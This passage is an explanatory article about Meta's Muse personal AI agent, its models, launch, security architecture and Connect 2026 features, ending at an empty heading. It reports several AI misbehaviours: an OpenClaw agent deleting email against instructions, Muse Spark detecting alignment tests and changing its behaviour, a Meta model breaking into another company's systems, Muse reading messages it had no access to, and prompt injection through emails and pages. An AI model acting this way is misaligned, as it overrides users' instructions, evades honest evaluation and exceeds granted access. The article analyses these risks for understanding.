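# Meta's Muse AI agent and its expansion at Connect 2026

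## How Meta came to build a personal AI agent

At its annual Connect conference on 23 September 2026, Meta put Muse, a personal AI agent barely two weeks old, at the centre of its plans. Muse makes bookings, buys things and writes emails for its user. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to the agent, and new abilities for Muse itself. He said Muse would also come to the company's smart glasses and virtual reality headsets. He predicted that it would become "the personal superintelligence that billions of people" use, as Fried reported in *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (2026).

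### Chatbots, agents and the name Muse

When a parent wants to bake with a child on Saturday, a chatbot can provide a recipe and a shopping list, but an agent can also buy the ingredients. It opens a grocer's website, fills the basket and pays. If the shop has run out of ground almonds, it picks a substitute or checks with the parent. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published in August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter each weekend and orders the ingredients.

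Chatbots and agents both use a language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. In an agent, other software treats part of that text as commands. It carries out a command, such as opening a page or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the agent needs the user. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's mistake carries over into the next step, and some steps, such as a payment or a deletion, are hard to undo. An agent's model therefore needs to be more reliable than a chatbot's at using tools, following instructions over a long job, and recognizing when to stop and check.

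Meta uses the name Muse for both an AI agent and the family of language models on which it built the agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the agent as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. The first of the models was Muse Spark. Since the spring, Meta AI, the company's ordinary assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps, has run on Muse Spark, so people can use a Muse model without using the agent.

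### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Before the Muse models, Meta had Llama, a family of open models that anyone could download and run. By the spring of 2025, Llama was in trouble. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to evaluate it. A Meta executive called the claim "simply not true", according to Weiss in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026).

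In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a data company for AI developers, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Wang regrouped Meta's AI work into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The accompanying hiring spree included pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. Entrepreneur lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that lost researchers to the new team.

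Zuckerberg set out the unit's purpose that summer in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities. Zuckerberg used "personal superintelligence" to mean giving each individual such an AI, one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to automate all work first and leave humanity to live on a dole. The letter also predicted that glasses would become people's main computing devices because they can see and hear what their wearer does. It outlined much of what Meta showed at Connect a year later, but it described no product, and the new unit spent its first nine months rebuilding the way Meta trains models.

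### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

While that work went on, Peter Steinberger, a software developer outside Meta, released a personal agent in November 2025. The open-source agent was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw, and its users typically let it work with their email, calendar and files. Within three months it had 180,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Parameter. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so the figure is a better measure of programmers' curiosity than of use. OpenClaw still drew the attention of large companies. Gizmodo reported that Meta tried to buy it, and Steinberger said that Zuckerberg had been briefly obsessed with it.

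Steinberger joined OpenAI instead, in February 2026. In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026), he said he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

About a week later, the best-known example came from Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. Yue had tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, telling it to check with her before acting, and it had worked well. When she used it on her real inbox, it began deleting email without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her post about the episode drew nearly 10 million views, and she called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) recounts the case in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering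 is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

How much Yue lost is less clear than the headlines suggest. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails, in a summary labeled "AI generated". The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page is more cautious, saying the agent "reportedly" tried to delete them. All these accounts trace back to Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the stop commands she sent.

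Yue's explanation matters more for what Meta did next. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent summarizes the earlier material to make room, which engineers call compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believed the volume of her real inbox had triggered compaction. A summary can leave things out, and a short instruction to ask first is easily lost. This remains Yue's best guess. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files beforehand, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes replies in which she said she might have missed one.

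On either account, the only safeguard was a line of text in the model's input. Nothing outside the model blocked deletions until Yue approved them. (Muse, by contrast, has a separate system, Sentinel, that allows or blocks its outside actions.) A toy inbox was too small to fill the context window, so it could not have exposed the problem.

### Muse Spark and the turn away from open models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The model was closed and available only through Meta's own services, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as "a clean break" from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open Muse models would follow.

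Meta trained Muse Spark in two skills that would be useful to a future agent: using tools and splitting a job among several copies of itself working in parallel. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives the example of planning a family trip to Florida, where one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for things to do with children. In this example, Muse Spark does research and gives advice but doesn't book anything. In a technical post of the same name, Meta conceded "performance gaps" in long agent tasks and in coding. The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis also found a gap in coding. It ranked Muse Spark fourth on its general index but gave it 47 on its coding index, compared with 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

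According to the technical post, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model would label a scenario an "alignment trap" and reason that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. In a follow-up, Meta found early evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, but judged that this was no reason to hold the release. When a model behaves well in a test it has detected, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with a user's real inbox.

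By then Meta was training a consumer agent modelled on OpenClaw under the internal name Hatch, and wanted to begin internal tests by the end of June, as Mann reported in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called 'Hatch'*. The company had built closed imitations of sites such as Reddit, Etsy and DoorDash for the agent to practise on. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*, Meta was testing its agents on Anthropic's models and planned to move them to Muse Spark later, which fits the weaknesses Meta had admitted in April. An internal memo leaked in August and summarised by The Next Web (2026) described an agent with its own computer that keeps working when the user closes the app. This broadly matches Muse, although Meta had not confirmed the details at the time.

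Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, was meant to address the gaps Meta had admitted. Its main addition was the ability to operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, which let it use websites that have no built-in way for other software to connect. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) says the model learned to write a short script when that is quicker and to click when that is simpler. In one demonstration, it took a smartphone video of an item for sale, extracted usable photos and filled in a Facebook Marketplace listing in the user's browser. In another, plans changed while it was ordering dinner for a party, and it altered the order without being told to.

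The context window also grew from about 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) to about a million. Meta said the model now compacts its history while keeping "the critical steps needed for later work". This change addresses the failure Yue suspected in her own case. The model came first on two leaderboards for tool use, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. It still trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in coding.

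### Zuckerberg's case for personal superintelligence

On 10 August Zuckerberg published the roughly 6,500-word essay that contains the baking example. It is the fullest statement of why Meta wants everyone to have an agent, a goal he presents as a matter of safety as well as convenience.

1. People hold different values, and no objective answer settles the trade-offs between them. A single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
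2. Whoever alone controls a superintelligence gains an unfair advantage over everybody else. This is true of a person, a company or a government, and also of an AI that controls itself.
3. The advantage disappears when everyone has one. If a single litigant had a superintelligent lawyer, that litigant could win while in the wrong. If all litigants had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg says the same of computer security, where widely available AI would help defenders repair every system.
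4. Safety therefore comes from a balance of power among many people and their agents, and the way to reach it is to distribute superintelligence widely.
5. An agent empowers its user only if it pursues the user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Zuckerberg calls this alignment, and adds that people will not trust agents that lack it. If billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved.
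6. An AI that improves itself could still upset the balance by outgrowing all the others. Labs must therefore spend enough computing power on self-improvement to stay competitive, and commit the large majority to goals that people set.

The third step depends on defence keeping pace with attack, and Zuckerberg is less sure of this in biology, where he asks for "additional humility" and would change strategy if harmful examples emerged. The fifth step looks weakest, because billions of people already use software whose workings they cannot inspect, and Yue, who works on alignment, trusted an agent after a small trial from which she could learn little about the real task.

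Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades and shares the essay's goal, objected to the whole design. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he argues that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, the users may be equal to one another and still all depend on Meta. In the lawyer example, every litigant would have a superintelligent lawyer, but one firm would employ all the lawyers. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, similarly complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that if everyone used systems of Meta's design, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

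In the essay, Zuckerberg promised to offer a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for new models, and release open models again. He also wanted several leading labs, whose models hold different values, to check each other. On the day the essay came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer.

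These promises only partly answer the objection. A private mode stops Meta from reading a user's data, but Meta could still change the model, raise the price or end the service. The board is part of a company that its founder controls, as the essay acknowledges. Open models come closest to answering the objection because users can run them without Meta's permission, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud.

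### Muse Spark 1.3

The last model before the launch, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on 2 September. In an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, Wang said the model's usability improvements would help with "personal agents that can work 24/7 on your behalf". Verdict reported that the model now asks clarifying questions when a request is vague, turns to the user when it gets stuck, and requests confirmation before significant changes.

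It was also much better at long tasks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports that the new model scored 98.1 on a test of recall over texts of half a million to a million tokens, compared with 55.5 for Muse Spark 1.2. The million-token window that Meta had advertised since July had therefore been much less dependable near its limit than its size implied. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 32.0 when only fully completed tasks counted, up from 17.9 and about level with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 31.4. With credit for partial completion, it scored 66.9. The benchmark's tasks are harder than booking a table, but the gap between the two scores suggests an agent that often gets most of the way through a task and then fails to finish it.

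Wang told Axios that Meta had increased its spending on safety and had not needed to pause any work. One of Meta's own models had broken into another company's systems during testing after a contractor gave it internet access. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had cited such break-ins in August when he asked what made Meta think anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Zuckerberg's essay says little about such control beyond asking labs to watch the objectives of self-improving systems carefully and to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harm. Meta opened Muse to the American public six days after Muse Spark 1.3.

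## The launch of Muse on 8 September 2026 and how the agent works

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People could use it through an iPhone or Android app, on the web at muse.ai, or by messaging it in WhatsApp, and Meta said support for its smart glasses would follow. Users must be at least 18, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse later became available in four countries, while people in India remained on a waiting list, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped*.

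### Free use and paid plans

Muse is free up to a limit. People who want more can pay $20 a month for the Power plan or $100 for the Maximum plan, according to Forkast. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users, and that the subscriptions help Meta cover the computing costs of "real power users".

Meta sets the paid plans' limits in tokens. According to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which draws on a November TechCrunch report, the $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan allows 3 billion, or six times the use for five times the price. The limits are large because an agent processes far more text than its user sees. At every step, the model processes the job's history again before producing the next command. If that history runs to 100,000 tokens and the job needs another 50 steps, this reprocessing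 alone uses 5 million tokens. A hundred such jobs would use up the $20 plan's weekly allowance, assuming Meta counts reprocessed tokens at the full rate.

Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, describes the free tier only as enough for "most of what people need". Someone who gives Muse a goal that will take months can't tell from this whether free use will last until the goal is reached.

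Muse has no advertising, and Meta says it keeps users' conversations away from its advertising systems. Wang said at the launch that the company was exploring ways to make money from commerce. Two weeks later, in the Connect keynote, Zuckerberg said Meta expected to profit over time "by taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, *Muse's mission*, 2026). Reece, a software developer, saw some good in a Meta product that doesn't depend on holding people's attention for advertisers. But a transaction fee would create its own bias, because Meta would earn more when Muse buys something than when it advises the user not to buy.

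### How Muse works on a goal

A conversation with Muse looks like a text thread. Users can give the agent a name and an avatar and choose how it writes to them. They can ask it to do a single errand, such as sending an email, or a much larger task, and ABC News mentions a year-long exercise plan and setting up a new business.

For larger goals, Muse works out a plan with the user based on the time and resources available, then starts on the parts it can do alone. Someone who wants to run a half-marathon in spring might get a training schedule that fits around the meetings in their calendar, and Muse can move the long run when a work trip fills a week. Meta also says Muse can negotiate, for instance to get a better price for a used car or lower a bill. The announcement contains no figures on how often this succeeds or how much it saves.

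Muse keeps working when the user closes the app, because the agent runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and the phone only connects to it. Muse can schedule jobs for later and split work among subagents that run at the same time. It contacts the user when something changes or it needs permission.

Muse also remembers details from earlier conversations and uses them to make unprompted suggestions. In Meta's example, a person has saved a recipe video on Instagram. Muse turns it into a grocery list, suggests a menu for the person's dinner party, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions, which the person may have mentioned only once, before it sends the invitations. If a friend has since developed a nut allergy, Muse may act on the old information and buy the wrong ingredients.

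Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. The email or saved video it learned them from would presumably remain, so someone who wants to remove a detail permanently may also have to delete the original or cut off Muse's access to it.

### Connectors and permissions

To do much of this, Muse needs access to the user's accounts and devices. These include email, calendars, finances, health and fitness apps and smart-home devices, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, which notes that Facebook and Instagram have access to far less personal information.

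Muse reaches many of these services through connectors. For the first set, Meta worked with the company behind each service to use its API, which lets other programs send requests to the service. Meta's engineers also wrote detailed instructions for Muse on how to use each connector effectively. Sheasha (2026), a software engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can itself write more connectors for services that have a suitable interface.

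If a service has no connector, Muse can use the service's website through its browser. Some companies object to this. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user who has Muse book a table there could therefore lose their account.

Users can limit what Muse does with a connected account. Meta separates permission to read from permission to act, so a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. A permission can also be limited to one task, one transaction or a set period. For example, someone planning a holiday could let Muse read their email for two weeks to find booking confirmations, after which the access would expire. Users can change a permission or disconnect a service at any time.

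Read-only access limits what Muse can do in an account, but it still leaves a risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides commands for an AI in material it reads. Anyone can email the user instructions meant for the agent, and Muse will come across them when it reads the inbox. Meta acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*.

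### Muse Secure VM and Sentinel

Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026. Sheasha writes that giving it access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". The engineers designed the system assuming that an attacker may already be influencing the agent through the data it reads, and tried to limit any resulting damage.

Every user gets a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. It runs Linux, has its own browser and storage, and holds the user's files and the passwords for connected accounts. No other user's agent can reach it. The language model runs elsewhere, so Muse sends some data out of the machine whenever it uses the model. Meta can also access data on the machine when it needs to run or secure the service. The promised Muse Confidential VM is meant to prevent this.

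Meta also divided each machine in two, because keeping users apart doesn't protect them from their own agents. Muse works inside an enclosed part, the runtime cell, where it reads web pages, runs programs and writes new ones. The safety software and the stored passwords are on the same machine but outside the cell. Even with full administrator rights inside the cell, Muse has only an ordinary user's rights outside it.

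Meta also removed two abilities that a Linux administrator normally has. One is inspecting other programs as they run, which could expose a password. The other is changing the machine's network settings, which could open a way around Sentinel.

Sentinel controls what leaves the machine. When Muse proposes an action, such as opening a page or sending a message, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and Muse can't override the decision. Yue's OpenClaw agent had no such outside check.

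How much this helps depends on which actions Sentinel treats as sensitive. In its launch announcement, Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples. It doesn't mention deleting email, which is what Yue's agent did.

Another program outside the cell checks what passes between Muse and the language model. It uses its own models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to look for signs of prompt injection and other threats.

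Muse can use a password without seeing it. Mathrubhumi reports that the system uses surrogate tokens in place of real credentials. Muse presents a token, and software outside the cell supplies the password. According to Meta, this protection also covers passwords that users type into Muse's browser. A malicious web page that tricked Muse into revealing a password would therefore get nothing useful, but it might still trick Muse into misusing an account that was already open.

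Muse also shows the user a record of everything it has done and plans to do, so a careful user has a chance to stop a mistake beforehand or trace it afterward.

Sheasha writes that even with these protections, Muse "can and will still make mistakes". On launch day, Meta opened its bug bounty programme for Muse to everyone. It pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for other valid reports.

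### A purchase from request to receipt

The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* reproduces one of Meta's promotional images for the launch, in which Muse offers to order Halloween costumes. Suppose a mother accepts the offer and asks for a dinosaur costume for her six-year-old, for less than $40, by 28 October. This order is invented, but the steps follow the published descriptions of how Muse works.

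1. Muse receives the message on its machine in the cloud, and the mother closes the app. If she has mentioned her son's clothes size before, Muse may not need to ask for it.
2. Muse opens its browser and compares several shops. The mother can watch the browser if she wants to. Each request for a page goes through Sentinel, which allows low-risk browsing without asking her.
3. Muse finds a costume for $34 and tries to email the shop to ask whether it runs small. The mother has let Muse read her email but not send any, so Sentinel blocks the message. Muse looks for a size chart on the shop's website instead.
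4. Muse puts the costume in the basket and fills in the delivery form. If the shop requires a login, Muse uses the stored password without seeing it.
5. Paying is a sensitive action, so Sentinel holds it back until the mother has agreed. She gets a message, checks the order and approves it. If she refuses, Muse can't go ahead with the payment.
6. Link, a payment service built by Stripe, issues a card number that works only once. Muse enters this number at the checkout. The shop receives its money without learning the number of the mother's real card, and Muse never sees that number either.
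7. The shop emails a receipt. Muse has permission to read the mother's email, so it can find the receipt and tell her when the parcel should arrive. The purchase also appears in the record of Muse's actions.

Because the card works only once, a thief who steals its number from the shop after the sale can't spend anything with it, and Muse can't reuse it for a second order. But the card doesn't prevent a wrong order. The Next Web points out that an agent that can complete a purchase can also complete the wrong one quickly. The mother's approval is the main defence against this, and it works only if she reads what she is approving. If Muse has chosen a costume for a four-year-old and she looks only at the price, the costume will arrive too small.

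Link's purchase protections reduce the cost of such a mistake. They cover lost or damaged items and price drops for free, allow returns without a fee, and include a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Meta says that Muse is the first AI agent they cover. It also promised to add Shop Pay as another way to pay, and support for the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use logins a person already has.

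### When Muse asks for approval

The mother had to approve only one step. A more cautious system could have asked her about every search, page and form, but she would soon have been tapping "yes" without reading, and the requests would no longer have protected her. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this danger in mind.

Anthropic has seen this happen with its own agents. Users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval. The loss of attention is more worrying, because the rare request that users should refuse may look much like the ones they have already approved. Anthropic responded by automating the safer approvals in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. People who use an agent to order Halloween costumes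 are unlikely to check its requests more carefully than programmers do.

Meta's solution is similar. Muse has to ask before sensitive actions, but it can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Permissions for a whole job also help, because the user makes one considered decision instead of many hurried ones, but that decision can cover things the user didn't foresee. For example, someone organising a party might let Muse send email for a week, thinking only of invitations. Unless they also limit the permission to the party, Muse could use it to answer their landlord.

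Low-risk actions can also be hard to identify, because steps that are harmless separately can do harm together. Reading an email and opening a web page are each usually safe, but if Muse opens a web address that contains text copied from the email, whoever runs the website receives that text. Sentinel can stop the request only if it recognises what the address contains.

Anthropic argues that any such probabilistic defence will miss some cases, and it has put most of its engineering effort into restricting what an agent can do. Muse's isolated environment and hidden passwords are restrictions of this kind, and they keep working even when the user has stopped reading the requests.

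### Whether Muse was the first agent "built for everyone"

Muse was not the first personal AI agent, though Meta's launch headline called it "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". OpenClaw had been available for ten months, and *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (Wheatley, 2026) names two others, Claw AI and NanoClaw. Genspark had launched Claw AI in March as a secure alternative to OpenClaw, so Meta wasn't the first to market an agent as secure either.

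In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, product designer Polat (2026) finds nothing fundamentally new in the technology. Polat writes that the main components had existed for over a year in agents such as OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that anyone could have done the same things six months earlier "with a bit of tinkering". But most people don't tinker. OpenClaw's users had to find a computer to run it on and adjust its settings files, whereas Muse's users only have to install an app. Polat thinks Muse may be the first agent to make sense to the average consumer.

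The cloud computer had a precedent too. The technology writer John Gruber, whom Reece quotes, called Muse "groundbreaking technically" because every user gets an entire virtual machine that persists between sessions. Reece answers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which people can use from a phone, provides an 8 GB server, the same size as Muse's. OpenAI had released all the pieces a few months earlier, but Reece thinks it hadn't put them together and that the name "Work" was a poor fit for the personal tasks people will want agents to do.

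If Reece is right, people could use an agent with its own cloud computer, without running any hardware at home, before Muse came out. Meta has a better case for the narrower claim that it was the first to turn such an agent into a simple app for people with no technical knowledge. On 8 September, Muse was available only to adults in the United States, not to "everyone".

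## The new abilities announced for the Muse app at Connect

Fifteen days after the launch, Meta announced several additions to the Muse app in the Connect keynote. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes how Wang and other executives demonstrated them with a mascot that looked like a plush toy. The additions were at different stages. Some extended things Muse could already do, the Mac version had been out for five days, and voice didn't reach users until November.

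The requests in this table are illustrations. The last column gives the position on the day of the keynote.

| Ability | A request that would use it | What Muse needs | Status on 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website analysis | Compare the cancellation rules of these three hotels | Its own browser, plus a login for private pages | Muse could already open and read websites |
| Trip organising | Plan a weekend away for two | A calendar, email and a way to pay | Muse could already plan and book trips |
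| Computer use on a Mac | Find the signed lease on my laptop | The Mac app and the user's permission in macOS | Mac app out since 18 September |
| New connectors | Book a table for four at seven | The user's account with the service | Partnerships announced |
| An email address for Muse | Ask the hotel whether it has a cot | No access to the user's own mailbox | Announced |
| Voice conversation | Rehearse a job interview with me | A microphone | Previewed, for release "soon" |
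| Live video | Talk to Muse face to face | A screen to show its avatar | Previewed |

### Websites and trips

Website analysis requires the least from the user. Muse opens a site in its cloud browser and answers questions about its content, and public pages don't require an account. The benefit grows with the number of pages, since a person can easily check one hotel's cancellation rules but may not bother to check ten.

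The task's safety depends on what else the user has connected to Muse. A prompt injection on one of those pages can do little more than spoil the answer, unless Muse can also access something worth stealing, such as the user's email.

Trip organising was less new than its place in the keynote suggested. At launch, Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* listed trip planning among Muse's abilities, and SiliconANGLE reported that Muse could book flights, bus tickets and restaurant tables. The other additions helped more with trips because they gave Muse better ways to reach the businesses and files involved.

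### Connectors for tables, tickets and music

Meta's newly announced partners include the restaurant booking service OpenTable, the event ticket seller Ticketmaster and the music service Spotify. *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the partnerships as a way to let Muse do more on its users' behalf.

Muse could in principle have used all three services through its browser. To book a table that way, it has to find the calendar on the page, pick the date, set the number of guests and work out which times are still free. A redesign of the page can cause errors. With a connector, Muse sends the restaurant service a request with the date, time and number of guests, and gets back a list of free tables. This is faster and uses fewer tokens, and Muse is less likely to book the wrong day by misreading a page.

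A connector also means that the service has agreed to work with the agent. People who book through OpenTable's connector don't risk losing their accounts for using an automated agent, as Resy's customers do.

The three partners differ in how much harm a mistake can do. The Spotify connection controls music, podcasts and audiobooks, according to a report NDTV carried on 24 September. Muse needs little supervision there because the user can skip a wrong album. A user may be unable to return Ticketmaster seats bought for the wrong night, and ticket purchases fall under the approval rule that Meta set for all purchases at launch.

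Connectors could also influence which businesses Muse recommends. Muse can book most reliably at restaurants on OpenTable, so when a user asks for "somewhere nice for dinner", it may never suggest a good restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. Meta's plan to take a small fee from transactions would give the company another reason to favour partners. Users can get round this by naming a restaurant or asking Muse to search more widely.

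### An email address for the agent

gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026) adds another item to the Connect list: an email address of Muse's own, from which it can send and receive messages for the user.

At launch, Muse sent email from the user's account, so it needed the user's permission to do that. With a separate address, Muse can write to a hotel and read the reply without using the user's mailbox. In the Halloween example, a separate address would have let Muse ask the shop about the costume's size even though the mother had given it only read access to her email.

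The separate address limits what a mistake exposes, but a message can still commit the user to something. If Muse tells a seller "we'll take it", the seller may reasonably expect to be paid. The address also lets strangers send text directly to the agent. Muse encounters a malicious email in the user's inbox only if it reads that email during a task, but it has to read what arrives at its own address to do its work.

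### Muse on a person's own Mac

Meta had two Mac apps by the time of Connect. The first, released on 19 August, was for its ordinary assistant, Meta AI, and let users share part of their screen and ask questions about it. Muse followed on 18 September. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early coverage, including a TechCrunch report that Muse could work with files, messages, calendar, notes and mail inside the Mac's own applications. *Meta lleva su IA a tu Mac* (Miranda, 2026) also reported the Muse release on 18 September.

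Five days later, Meta presented Mac control as part of Muse's expansion. According to gen-ai.news, Muse can navigate and operate Mac applications by itself. Shabanov (2026), in *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse*, reported on 27 September that Meta was still preparing persistent screen viewing, which would let Muse view the display continuously.

Computer use works through screenshots and clicks, so Muse can operate Mac programs that weren't designed for agents. It can also access files that exist only on the laptop, which the cloud machine can't reach unless the user uploads them.

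The same access removes much of the protection that Meta built around the cloud machine. That machine starts almost empty, and Muse finds only what the user has connected or uploaded. A Mac may hold ten years of photographs, tax returns and private messages, and its owner is usually logged in to most of its programs. Hiding passwords from Muse helps less when the Mail app is already signed in.

Sentinel checks what leaves the cloud machine, but when Muse clicks "Send" in the Mac's Mail app, the email goes out over the user's own internet connection. Sentinel could still check the command on its way to the Mac, but to judge it properly, it would need data showing that a click at that point on the screen sends an email, and what the email contains.

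Mistakes on the Mac are also harder to undo. If Muse deletes a file from its cloud machine, the user may still have the original at home, but recovering an original deleted from the Mac requires a backup. Another difference is that Muse can't operate a laptop that is asleep.

### Permissions on the Mac

Users can limit Muse's access to each connected service and opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. On a Mac, the operating system adds its own permissions. Apple's *Control what you share on Mac* explains that an app must request permission before it first uses something such as the camera, the microphone or the user's files, and that the user can change the answer later. Apple's *Allow apps to automate and control other apps* covers a separate permission that lets one app operate another, for example to set up a reminder.

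These permission requests matter more for agents than for most software. The Mac App Store requires apps to run in a sandbox, which restricts their access to the rest of the computer. Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, notes that the Mac apps for Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude are distributed outside the store, and that the ChatGPT and Claude apps do too much outside the sandbox to qualify for it. When an app has no sandbox, macOS restricts it mainly through permission requests.

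The macOS permissions are coarse. An app that is allowed to see the screen can see whatever appears there, including a bank balance or a message from a friend. Anthropic adds a narrower check to computer use in Claude Code. Even after the user has granted the macOS permissions, Claude must ask the first time it needs each application. The request names the application, lists extras such as clipboard access, and shows how many other applications will be hidden while Claude works. The approval lasts only for that session.

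Muse asked Jason Aten, a contributing editor at Inc. magazine, about a conversation he was having in Messages, although he says he had never given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." Tsai reproduces the exchange from The Verge.

Muse's answer is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model generates explanations of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and may get them wrong. Even a correct explanation would be little comfort, because an on-screen preview can contain a whole short message, and someone who has refused Muse access to Messages will expect it not to read messages there either. *Apple endurece la seguridad de macOS* (Miranda, 2026) reports that by 2 October Apple was planning to tighten macOS permissions in response.

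### Voice and avatars, from preview to release

Reports from Connect gave different impressions of whether people could already talk to Muse. gen-ai.news listed video avatars among the main additions and gave no later release date. Huamani and Ortutay wrote that users "will be able to" hold voice conversations and video chats with their agent. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) also reports that Zuckerberg promised voice "soon". Shabanov reported that voice calls in the browser were still in preparation, which left open the possibility that the phone app was further ahead.

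On 5 November, six weeks after the Connect keynote, Meta announced in *Give Your Muse a Voice* that it was releasing real-time conversations on mobile, the web and the Mac at the same time. The company wrote that it had "previewed" the feature at Connect.

Users start a conversation by tapping a phone icon in the top right corner of the app. They can listen to the voice alone, keep the avatar beside the conversation text, or have the avatar fill the screen. They can choose from hundreds of voices, and Meta suggests a New Yorker or a pirate. They can also interrupt, which requires the software to keep listening while it speaks and to stop when they cut in.

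Meta suggests using voice to rehearse a presentation, or to think aloud about a holiday before the plan is clear enough to type. Muse can start on tasks during the conversation. Spoken replies have to come almost at once, but a task such as comparing flights may take minutes, so Muse must keep talking while the task runs in the background.

The avatar changes its expression while the user is talking, which Meta says is "so you can tell it's following along". A nod can show that the software has registered speech and perhaps its tone, but not that Muse has understood "the Friday after next" correctly. People take a nod from another person as a sign of understanding, so they may be less likely to check the date when the avatar nods. Voice also makes it harder for users to check what they are approving. A user who is cooking can't easily inspect an order on the screen, and a spoken summary may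 leave out the detail that is wrong.

In a "live video" call, the user sees Muse as a moving, speaking avatar, according to Meta's November announcement. The announcement doesn't mention Muse seeing the user through a camera, so a person with a leaking tap can describe it aloud but may not be able to show it.

Meta released voice first in the United States. Blake (2026) noted in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* that Canada's App Store didn't have the Muse app at all. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* that Muse impressed Android Authority in a hands-on trial, but that was before voice was available. Meta said voice would come to its smart glasses and the Muse Charm later.

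### One trip, before and after

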